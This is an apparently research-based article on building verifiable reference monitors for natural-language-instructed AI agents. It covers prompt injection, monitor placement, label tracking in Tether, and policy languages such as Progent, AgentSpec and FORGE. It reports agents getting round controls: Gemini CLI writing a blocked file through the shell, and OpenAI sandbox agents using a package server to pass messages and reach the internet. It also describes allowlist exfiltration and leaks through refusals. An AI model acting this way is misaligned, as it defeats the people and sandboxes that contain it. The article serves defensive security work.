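# Verifiable reference monitors for AI agents instructed in natural language

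## What a reference monitor requires, and why natural language makes it harder

A reference monitor allows or denies each action of an untrusted program according to a policy, which is a formal, unambiguous statement of which actions the program may take in which circumstances. The idea dates from the early 1970s, and operating systems use it to keep one program out of another program's files. Over the past three years or so, AI agents have come into wide use as a new kind of untrusted program. An agent is a language model that reads documents, sends emails and runs commands for a person who instructs it in ordinary sentences. Security researchers want reference monitors for agents too, ideally ones they can prove correct. Much of the engineering is old, but the limits on an agent's authority now come from the user's sentences, which are ambiguous.

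### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, partly because separate machines were expensive. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) identified the main obstacle as the malicious user, a person with a legitimate account who writes a program to seize control of the operating system and read other people's data. Guards and locked doors can't stop someone who already has an account, so the protection had to be built into the mechanism that runs users' programs.

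Anderson divided the system into subjects, meaning the users and programs that act, and objects, meaning the files, devices and programs they act on. An access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object, such as reading or writing. The reference monitor checks every access against these entries. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

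- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the checks, the checks are worthless.
- The system must always invoke it, a requirement that security engineers now call complete mediation. If the system suspends checking for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for saying that it works.

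GCOS III, a mainframe operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and teams hired to break in had repeatedly succeeded.

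Anderson put little weight on such break-in tests as evidence of safety, because they can reveal flaws but can't show that a system is secure. This is why the list includes the requirement of complete analysis. The same reasoning applies to the attack statistics that AI companies now publish.

The monitor also depends on things outside itself. Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that the hardware works, and that someone protects the terminals and communication lines. "Trusted computing base" is the modern term for everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. It includes the monitor and the policy, and designers try to keep it small because a failure in any part can break the guarantee.

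An Android phone shows how these pieces work together. To open a file, an app must make a system call, a request in a fixed format, which the operating system checks before opening the file. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes this arrangement more generally: subjects such as processes make requests, and an enforcement mechanism authorizes operations on objects such as files and sockets. Android denies third-party apps direct access to other apps' parts of the file system, following the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the permissions a task needs. The operating system and the stored permissions are part of the trusted computing base, but the app is not. Even a buggy or malicious app therefore can't directly open other apps' files, as long as the operating system enforces the permissions correctly.

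### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text) and outputs probabilities for the next one. It becomes an agent when the software around it, often called the harness, lets its output cause actions. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation with named arguments, such as `send_email(to=..., subject=..., body=..., attachments=...)`. The harness runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

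*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool call to a system call, since both are a fixed interface through which a program reaches files, networks and other programs. That interface is an obvious place to put a monitor. The comparison is strongest for an agent with a few narrow tools. It is weaker if one of the tools runs arbitrary shell commands, because that tool alone can do nearly everything the computer can do. Anderson made a similar distinction in 1972, when he wrote that a secure system for database queries was feasible on existing machines, provided that users could only make queries and not write programs.

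The characteristic attack on agents is prompt injection, in which text in material the agent reads makes it act against its user's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. If an applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

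Database software once had a similar-looking problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which mark the typed text as data so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no equivalent marking. The recruiter's request and the applicant's CV reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. For this reason David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges causes to act on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but David C expects no complete fix for language models and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

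### Why the model counts as untrusted

Models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These improvements raise the question of whether a monitor is still worth the effort.

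The figures are good, but Anderson distrusted this kind of evidence. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also do not choose attacks at random; they keep using the ones that work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a larger Gray Swan exercise with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model complied at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even 0.5% is a high rate for an agent that handles thousands of emails a day.

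A model can also misbehave without an attacker, by misreading a request or pursuing a goal its user never set. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation got past their network restrictions with no outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities among others, therefore makes no assumptions about how the model behaves. It treats the model as untrusted, which means that the security argument has to hold whatever the model outputs, just as an operating system has to cope with any system call from a hostile program. The argument then still holds if the model is replaced with another. A robust model still helps, because the monitor has fewer harmful actions to block.

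Many products instead rely on rules in the prompt, such as an instruction to stay inside one folder. Li and colleagues graded common defences against Anderson's requirements, and prompt rules met none of them. The model may not follow the rules, so they are easy to bypass. Injected text arrives in the same input and can override them. Nobody can verify their effect, because it depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. Defences outside the model did better, but Li and colleagues gave only partial credit for verifiability when a monitor's correctness depended on a model.

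*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor outside the model that acts as the only proxy between the model and the tool server, so that every tool call passes through one checking function. ARM runs in a separate process, and the agent cannot change its rules. It has four layers of deterministic checks, any of which can deny a call. The argument for this design is decent but has two weaknesses. Complete mediation holds only if whoever installs ARM leaves no other route to the tools, and testing each layer separately gives weaker assurance than a proof that the whole monitor works.

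### From fixed permissions to a sentence

A monitor that meets all three requirements still needs a policy, and phones and agents differ in where that policy comes from. An Android developer writes an app for a fixed set of jobs, picks the permissions it needs from a list, and asks the user to approve them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no such developer. The user states the task directly, and the task differs between conversations and can change while the agent is working. Someone or something has to work out from the user's words which permissions the agent should have.

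Suppose an office agent can search files, look up contacts and send email, and a user asks it to "summarise the vendor report and send it to Alice." A colleague could probably do this without asking any questions, but a monitor needs exact values, and the request contains hardly any of them.

The folder may hold a draft and a final version of the report, or reports on two vendors. The address book may list one Alice in purchasing and another who works for the vendor, and the Alice in purchasing may have both a work address and a private one. The word "it" presumably refers to the summary, but someone who wanted Alice to have the figures might expect the raw file as an attachment. The difference matters a good deal if the file contains confidential prices. The instruction also doesn't limit the number of emails. One seems right, but the agent might notice a mistake in the summary and try to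 send a correction.

A colleague fills these gaps with what they already know, such as that tomorrow's meeting is with the Alice in purchasing and that nobody sends price lists to vendors. This helps them infer the user's intent, meaning what the user meant to authorize, which the words express incompletely.

A policy that lets the agent read any file and send any email is over-permissive, because it allows actions the user did not authorize. The agent can complete the task, but if the vendor has planted text in the report to get the price list mailed to an outside address, the agent can send that email too, even when the monitor enforces the policy correctly. A tighter policy would let the agent read only the final report and send one email, without attachments, to Alice's work address. This would block the email to the outside address, but it would also stop the agent from opening the annex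 that holds half of the report's figures, and from attaching the file if the user wanted it attached. A policy that blocks what the user authorized is over-restrictive.

The annex also shows how a task can change as it runs. Nobody knew that the agent would need a second file until it opened the first. Any expansion of the policy must be authorized by the user or by rules fixed beforehand. Text in the report can't serve as authorization because the vendor wrote it, even though the agent learns of the annex from that text.

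### Two questions to keep apart

The path from request to result has four stages: intent, policy, monitor and effect. The user puts an intent into words. A translator, which can be a model, a program or a person, turns the words into a policy. The monitor checks each tool call against the policy, and the calls it allows take effect.

A mathematical proof can, in principle, settle whether the monitor enforces the policy, because both have exact definitions. Such a proof doesn't help determine whether the policy matches the user's intent, which is in the user's head and for which the available evidence is a short sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this point and lists checking policies against users' instructions as an open research problem, along with a proposed criterion for a correct translation.

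Even a monitor with proofs can allow actions the user did not intend. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language for agents and a monitor whose core functions have proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The monitor can enforce a rule that an address must come from a trusted directory. But if an attacker has tampered with the directory so that it returns the wrong address, the monitor will allow an email to the wrong Alice, because the email complies with the rule. The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that the user had in mind but nobody wrote into the policy.

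*Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only release or refuse actions will either refuse some legitimate work or release some attacks. It has to decide when the agent proposes an action, but whether the user would approve often depends on intent that nobody could specify in advance.

Researchers can measure how often each error occurs, and many use the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* simulates office, chat, travel and banking environments, pairs 97 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and places the attackers' text in material the agent reads. Fixed functions inspect the environment, for instance to check whether money has left an account, so no language model has to judge the outcome. The main measures are utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes (with or without an attack), and attack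 success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Scores from different years are not quite comparable. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in a later version of the benchmark. The whole increase comes from the office suite, which grew from 240 cases to 560 and is now 59% of the total. The official checks also record whether the attacker reached the goal, not whether the agent did something forbidden. *The Same Zero* (2026) audited runs on the banking tasks and found 11 attacks at the level of tool calls that the checks had missed. *Bounded Agents* notes that an injected call can run without being counted if the data it was meant to steal has not yet reached the agent.

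*Bounded Agents* also sorts 18 failure cases by cause. In 14, the attacker's action had the same type as the one the user's task required, as when both send an email and the policy refers only to sending email. In the other four, the policy lacked a rule about a combination of actions. Both causes are gaps in the policy, so even a monitor that enforced it perfectly would have let all 18 through.

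## Making sure every action reaches the monitor

A monitor can check only the actions that pass through it, and an agent's action passes through several layers of software before it takes effect. Suppose the office agent emails Alice her summary by running a short script. The model produces a tool call that names the script, which is then started by a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The script makes system calls to open the summary and connect to a mail server, and the email leaves over the network. A designer can put the monitor at any of these four points. The choice determines what information the monitor has about an action and which actions can bypass it.

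### Four places for a monitor

A gateway for tool calls sits closest to the user's request. If the agent calls `send_email`, the gateway receives the recipient, the text and the attachments as separate values, so a rule like "only to Alice's work address" is easy to write. ARM works at this level.

A gateway is weak because it relies on each tool's name and description being accurate. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, tested a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a code change as advertised and then silently deletes a system file. Both the call and its output look harmless, so a monitor that inspects only those cannot distinguish this tool from one that just checks the change. Tools that aren't malicious can also cause problems. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that tools come with natural-language descriptions and do not declare their side effects, so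 someone has to work out which calls are irreversible.

At the shell, the monitor receives the text of a command. That is enough to check a command that prints one named file, but `python send.py` reveals only the name of a script. Shell commands can also bypass checks built into other tools. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that their path checks were in individual tools. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even with approval prompts switched off, but its shell tool had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The model was trying another way to finish the job, without any attack prompting it.

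Programs normally need system calls to reach files, other programs or the network, so a monitor at that layer also covers scripts and any programs they start. But most of an action's meaning is lost at that layer. A tracer can record that a process read one file and sent some bytes to an address, but not whether the user asked for this. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a prompt injection inside a tool's response is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. It proposes joining the two layers, so that the upper one decides what a tool call permits and the lower one enforces that decision on the running program.

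A network proxy, a program through which all outgoing traffic passes, can stop data from leaving but can't prevent purely local damage, such as a deleted file. Encryption limits it further. If Alice and an attacker receive mail through the same server, the proxy needs the recipient's address to tell them apart, and it can read that address only if it can decrypt the traffic.

A monitor must be in the right position, and it must also act before an action takes effect. In the test with the malicious tool, one existing defence that watched system events correctly flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. Joos and Pradel's own monitor, AgentBouncer, holds each system call until it has decided whether to allow the call. In 340 attacks on a coding agent, it cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks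 as before. However, a language model makes the decisions that no fixed rule covers, so nobody can prove that those decisions will be right.

### Tether: run the command first, commit it later

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, combine low-level tracing with fixed rules. Their monitor, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, doesn't try to predict what a shell command will do. It runs the command in isolation and looks at the result:

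1. Tether starts the command in a copy-on-write layer. The command can read the real files, but any change goes into a temporary copy.
2. A tracer records the system calls, and a proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. An inference program translates this record into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
4. The monitor checks each abstract action against the policy.
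5. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

*Kairos* also holds effects at the system boundary. Network requests need separate treatment because a program often waits for a reply before it continues. Tether's proxy therefore decides whether to release each request based on the actions recorded so far, and it can't recall a request after releasing it.

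Tether's third step handles the gap between a command and its meaning conservatively. System calls don't show what a program does with data in memory, so if a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats B as containing data from A, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real transfer.

To follow data over many commands, Tether uses provenance labels, which are marks that record where a value came from and how sensitive or trusted it is. The test policy has four levels of confidentiality, Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and two of integrity, Trusted < Untrusted. Every file has a label σ(file). The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, has a label T. Write a ⊔ b for the lowest label that is at least as high as both a and b. The main update rules are then:

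- When the agent reads a file, T becomes T ⊔ σ(file).
- When it writes to a file from its context, σ(file) becomes σ(file) ⊔ T.
- When a program copies one file to another, the destination takes the source's label, or a higher one if the destination folder requires it. T stays the same, because the model has not read the contents.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that uploads status reports to GitHub. The agent may read a company's server inventory but must not send it to GitHub. The inventory is initially labeled Sensitive and the report Public, and one rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

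| Command | Inferred action | Label of the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | Public | Allow |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(inventory, report)` | Public before, Sensitive after | Allow |
| 3. Upload the report again | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that checks each command on its own must allow both or deny both. Tether can distinguish them because the second command changed the report's label. If the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, each copy inherits the label and the same rule denies the upload. The agent can still upload an unrelated public file.

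### What Tether's results cover

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering on production-like systems. Some runs contained only a legitimate task, and others also had a hidden harmful one. Tether blocked all 199 in-scope attacks on the first benchmark and all 145 on the second. It also blocked something in 2.3% of the harmless runs on the first and 5.0% on the second.

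Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks in the same recordings, with false alarms in 9.7% of harmless runs. Giving it Tether's policy in writing lowered the false alarms to 3.5%, slightly below Tether's combined 4.7%, but it then caught only 89.2% of attacks. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, with or without the policy.

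The perfect score depends heavily on which runs counted as in scope. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs they could not replay, runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether doesn't model, and attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as an agent planting a flaw in a file it has permission to edit. Among the replayable runs outside the main test, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena would have required understanding the content. A stricter policy that forbids background processes and databases could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but it would also stop legitimate work that needs them.

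A second reason for caution is that the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs. A language model proposed rules, and the researchers tested each version until it no longer blocked too much. They also set the labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description. The error rates are therefore probably somewhat too low, and they are weak evidence of how Tether would do with a policy written for unfamiliar tasks.

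Whether a denial is a false alarm can also depend on what the user meant. Fifty of the 74 false alarms came from edits to protected system files that the task had not explicitly requested, some of them made during software installation. Sistla and colleagues regard these as correct denials, but someone who asks an agent to install a package presumably wants the changes that the installation needs, so the policy is too restrictive for that user. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files. Tether could not determine whether the agent had used the files' contents, so it treated them as used.

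The proofs concern the part of Tether that makes the decisions. In Lean, Sistla and colleagues proved four properties that hold for every policy in Tether's language:

- Adding a permissive rule never overturns a denial by an existing rule.
- If a policy includes another policy as a requirement, nothing in the first can override a denial by the second.
- The order in which someone writes the rules makes no difference.
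- A denied action leaves all labels and privileges as they were.

They also proved seven guarantees about the particular policy in the tests. For example, Secret data can reach only local hosts, and an agent can't gain administrator privileges after reading Sensitive or Untrusted data. The guarantees hold for sequences of actions of any length. The proofs use induction, showing that if a guarantee holds before an allowed action, it still holds afterwards. A language model drafted the proofs, but this doesn't make them less reliable, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

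All of this concerns abstract actions. If the tracer misses a copy, the report keeps its Public label, and the monitor lets the inventory leave the company even though it follows its policy correctly. Sistla and colleagues call the translation from system calls to abstract actions the "semantic contract". They have tested it but not proved it. Their test program generates chains of file operations, carries each one out by a randomly chosen method, and compares Tether's decision with the correct one.

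They also told a model to get past the monitor in ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed gaps, including a failure to track hard links, which are second names for the same file. This is encouraging, but ten tasks is a small sample. Another model also discarded any action it judged to be out of scope, and a real attacker would try those actions first.

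### Two ways around a check

Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran a list of supposedly safe commands without asking. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the list included a basic network test that contacts an outside server when it looks up a name. Text planted in a code file could make the agent read passwords or keys and send them out in that lookup without asking the user. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the public record of the flaw, attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist". Version 1.0.4 fixed it.

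Every command here went through a check, but the check ran at the shell and relied on whether the command was generally considered safe. The data left at the network layer, where nothing stopped it. Tether would treat such a lookup as a network action and apply its rules on sensitive data.

The second failure happened at OpenAI in 2026, in the evaluations where agents got past their network restrictions. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but could install software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents discovered that they could leave files on this server for agents in other sandboxes to read, and they used it to exchange messages. Artifactory also had internet access for fetching packages, and the agents exploited a flaw to make it send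 other requests on their behalf.

The first message appeared on 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July without understanding what the agents had been using it for. By 8 July, the agents had regained both the message board and internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July.

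Artifactory was a confused deputy, because the restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but nothing checked the server's requests against the permissions of the agents that had caused them. Installing Tether in each sandbox might not have helped much. If the policy listed Artifactory as a permitted host, Tether would have recorded only permitted traffic, because the request to the outside world would have started on a different machine. Complete mediation therefore requires either monitoring every service that can act for the agent or removing that service's ability to pass requests on. OpenAI says it has since built controls to prevent a single compromised service from opening a route to the internet.

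*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident shows poor implementation and doesn't prove that containment is impossible. That seems right, although the paper concedes that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Package servers are such services, and most software development needs them.

### What a refusal gives away

Even a monitor that catches every action can leak information by refusing. In an example from *Causality Laundering*, an agent under an attacker's influence tries to read a salary record. The monitor denies the call, but the agent may infer that the record exists and is protected. It can then mention this in an email to an outsider. Label tracking misses the leak because the agent received no file contents to label. One refusal reveals little, but an agent that tries hundreds of names can compile a list of what the organization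 is protecting.

ARM, the monitor in that paper, keeps a graph of tool calls, results and refusals. It links each refusal to the next tool call and blocks that call. In a hand-built test, ARM blocked an email that revealed the existence of a protected file, while a simpler version without the graph let it through.

An agent may escape the rule by waiting one step before sending the email, and the rule also blocks harmless calls that come right after a refusal. Taken literally, the published algorithm counts each blocked call as a new refusal, so it would block the next call too, and so on. The paper reports no false-positive rate, and I expect a usable version to need exceptions for calls that send nothing outside.

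Tether has the same gap, because a denied action provably leaves all labels unchanged. That is correct for the files, since nothing happened to them, but the agent may have learned something from the denial. A simple partial remedy is to give the same answer for a forbidden file as for one that doesn't exist. However, honest agents work better if they know why a step failed. AgentBouncer adds an explanation of each denial to the tool's output so that the agent can notice and avoid a malicious tool. For most tasks the explanation is probably more useful than the secrecy, but not where a file's existence is itself confidential.

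### How much has to be trusted

ARM's enforcement code is about 910 lines long, so it comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the whole monitor. But analysing that code can't show that every tool call goes through it.

Tether covers far more of what an agent can do, so its trusted computing base is large. Sistla and colleagues include the kernel, the tracer, the copy-on-write file system, the network proxy, the inference program, and Lean with its compiler and runtime. Other low-level monitors make similar assumptions. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which traces agents' file and process activity from inside the Linux kernel, assumes that the kernel is sound and that the agent has not gained control of it. Linux is far larger than GCOS III, which Anderson already considered too big to analyse.

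So Tether meets the requirement only for the component that makes the decision. People can read its rules and check its proofs, but they have to rely on testing and experience for the components that report the agent's actions to Tether. This is still an improvement over having a model review commands. When someone finds a way past Tether, developers can fix a specific bug, whereas correcting a model's instructions may not stop the next similar attack.

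The assumption about the kernel deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Sistla and colleagues exclude kernel exploits and sandbox escapes from their guarantees, as does most work on sandboxing. But the agents at OpenAI found previously unknown flaws in the package server and later gained administrator access to a research cluster. An agent with those abilities may well look for flaws in the kernel or the tracer too.

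Designers can reduce the problem by giving the agent fewer ways to act. Tether, for example, blocks some fast input and output channels that its tracer can't follow. The office agent doesn't need a shell, and a small gateway can check its few tools, provided that the tools are trustworthy. A coding agent must run programs that nobody has examined, so its monitor has to depend on the kernel.

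## Policy languages for agents

Once every action reaches the monitor, the policy determines which ones take effect. People write policies in a policy language, a notation with exact rules for deriving a decision from a policy and a proposed action. The language limits which actions a policy can tell apart. For example, if it cannot refer to an email's recipient, a policy cannot allow an email to one person and block the same email to another.

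In the office agent example, suppose the user means the Alice who works for the vendor and wants her to check the summary for mistakes. The email has to leave the company, so the policy can't ban outside email. Suppose also that a second agent is updating the company's confidential price list for the same user, that the two agents can exchange messages, and that one monitor covers both.

### Four levels of policy

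The simplest policy for the emailing agent lists tools:

```
allow search_files, read_file, lookup_contact, send_email
```

This stops the agent from deleting files, but it still allows an email to any address, including an attacker's.

The next level adds conditions on arguments. The request contains no address, so someone who writes the policy before the agent starts can only give a pattern for the vendor's domain:

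```
allow search_files
allow read_file       when path match "/reports/vendor.*"
allow lookup_contact  when name == "Alice"
allow send_email      when to match ".*@vendor\.example"
                      and attachments.length == 0
```

The monitor now denies the email to the attacker. It still allows an email to the vendor's sales director or a tenth email to Alice.

Catching those requires a policy that refers to what happened earlier. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a language from Google in which a policy is a pattern for the whole sequence of tool calls:

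```
search_files* .
(lookup_contact(name="Alice")@c || read_file(path=PREDICATE(is_vendor_report))) .
send_email(to=PREDICATE(address_in_c))
```

The star means "any number of times", the dot means "and then", and `||` lets two steps happen in either order. The marker `@c` stores the result of the contact lookup, and each `PREDICATE` is a short Python function that returns true or false. The sales director's address isn't in the stored result, so the monitor denies that email. It also denies a second email to Alice, because the pattern ends after the first.

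Tiffany and colleagues tested whether such policies would let any attack through if the attacker fully controlled the agent. Policies that a language model wrote for each task ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of tools did.

An unwanted action can still fit the pattern. Suppose text in the report makes the emailing agent ask the pricing agent for its figures and put them in the summary. Each agent reads its own file, and one email goes to Alice. The same tool calls occur in an ordinary run, when the figures stay with the pricing agent. Unless the policy inspects the text of the email, a rule about the sequence of tool calls has to allow both runs or deny both. A policy at the fourth level can refer to what influenced an action, so it can deny the email when the price list contributed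 to it and allow it otherwise.

This fourth level adds less within a single agent, because a cautious monitor has to treat everything in the model's context as an influence, as Tether does with its context label. If the emailing agent had opened the price list itself, the rule would amount to "no outside email after reading the price list", which a third-level language can also express. The fourth level helps when several agents work side by side, or when the policy traces a single argument, such as an address, to its source.

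### Progent: tool names and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, work at the second level. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and lists conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, check the length of a list or match a text pattern. When the agent proposes a call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for that tool and puts the "forbid" rules first.
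2. It goes through them in order, and the first rule whose conditions all hold decides.
3. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

A rule can also specify whether a blocked call stops the agent, prompts the user, or returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

Progent's rules cannot refer to earlier calls. Instead, a language model proposes a new policy as the agent learns more. In one example, the agent finds out that the user's Slack name is `alice`, and the new policy allows Slack messages only to `alice`. This achieves some of what Sapien's stored variables do, but a model has to connect the earlier result to the new rule while the agent is running.

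With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. Most of the remaining successes on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules brought the rate on ASB to 0%, but whoever wrote them had to know which tools to trust.

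### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforcement

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed for software agents, robots and self-driving cars, starts from an event. A rule for the office agent could look like this:

```
rule @check_recipient
trigger send_email
check !is_vendor_contact
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment (for example, a car's sensors detect a pedestrian) or the end of the task. When the trigger occurs, the monitor evaluates the checks and, if all are true, carries out the enforcement. Here, an email to anyone other than a vendor contact pauses the agent until the user decides. The other general options are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider is a poor defence against prompt injection, because the attacker may already control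 the model.

AgentSpec allows any action that triggers no rule. If the policy's author forgets about file deletion, AgentSpec lets the agent delete files, whereas Progent blocks it. Allowing actions by default makes sense for a robot with a few known hazards, but it's risky for an agent with many tools.

AgentSpec is hard to assign to one of the four levels. Its notation has no operators for order or influence, but each check is a Python function that receives the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. A check can therefore depend on almost anything in the agent's history, although a reader of the rule sees only the function's name.

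In the code test, an agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The share rises to 91% after excluding two bug categories, because inspection showed that the agent's programs in those categories did not contain the bug. Without AgentSpec, the simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With AgentSpec it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the checks took one to three milliseconds. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the results show that AgentSpec can express useful rules but are weaker evidence about risks that nobody has described yet.

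### FORGE: rules over a graph of events

FORGE is a monitor for policies at the fourth level. It first appeared in February 2026 under the name PCAS. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports that this early version raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. The current version, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), records each message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph. An edge runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. For example, when a model produces a message, FORGE adds an edge to it from every message in the model's context.

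The policy consists of rules in Datalog, a logic language that database researchers developed for queries. In the rules below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).

Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

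An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The definition is recursive, because `Tainted` appears on both sides of the second rule, so it covers chains of dependencies of any length. `HasSecret` works the same way. The last rule denies an action that sends data outside if both untrusted input and sensitive data may have influenced the action.

In the run where the figures leak, the monitor has these facts, leaving out edges that the argument doesn't need:

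```
UntrustedInput(report).     DependsOn(email, report).
SensitiveInput(prices).     DependsOn(message, prices).
ExternalSend(email).        DependsOn(email, message).
```

Here `message` is the pricing agent's reply to the emailing agent. The monitor derives the denial in six steps:

1. `Tainted(report)`, because the report is untrusted input.
2. `Tainted(email)`, because the email depends on the report.
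3. `HasSecret(prices)`, because the price list is sensitive input.
4. `HasSecret(message)`, because the message depends on the price list.
5. `HasSecret(email)`, because the email depends on the message.
6. `Deny(email)`, from steps 2 and 5 and the fact that the email goes outside.

On the ordinary day there is no such message. The email is still tainted because it summarises a text the vendor wrote, but the monitor can't derive `HasSecret(email)`, so it doesn't deny the email.

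This kind of derivation always ends. Datalog rules can't create new objects, so they can only combine the events and values already in the facts. With four events, there are at most four possible facts of the form `Tainted(...)` and sixteen of the form `DependsOn(..., ...)`. Each step adds a fact and none removes one, so the process eventually stops. For a fixed policy, the time it takes grows only polynomially with the number of facts.

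FORGE also permits `not`, as in a rule that denies a protected call if there is no approval. Unrestricted use of `not` could allow contradictory rules such as "P holds if P does not hold". FORGE therefore requires stratified negation, which means the rules fall into layers and `not` can apply only to what an earlier layer has completely settled. Every set of facts then has exactly one result. Rules can also call outside functions, for instance to search a text. In that case, the argument for termination holds only if those functions finish and don't keep producing new values.

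Policies can contain rules for `Allow` as well as `Deny`. If the monitor derives both for the same action, the denial takes precedence. If it derives only `Allow`, the action goes ahead, and if it derives neither, the operator's chosen default applies. As in Tether, adding an `Allow` rule therefore never cancels a denial, but adding other kinds of rules can. For example, if a call is denied for lack of approval, a careless new rule about what counts as approval can let it through.

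In FORGE, a denied action never takes effect, provided that the monitor checks every action (complete mediation) and the facts describe events and their dependencies faithfully. Extra edges in the graph only cause needless denials, but a missing edge can hide a leak. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two Python libraries, so a program that opens a network connection in some other way bypasses it.

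### How well FORGE works

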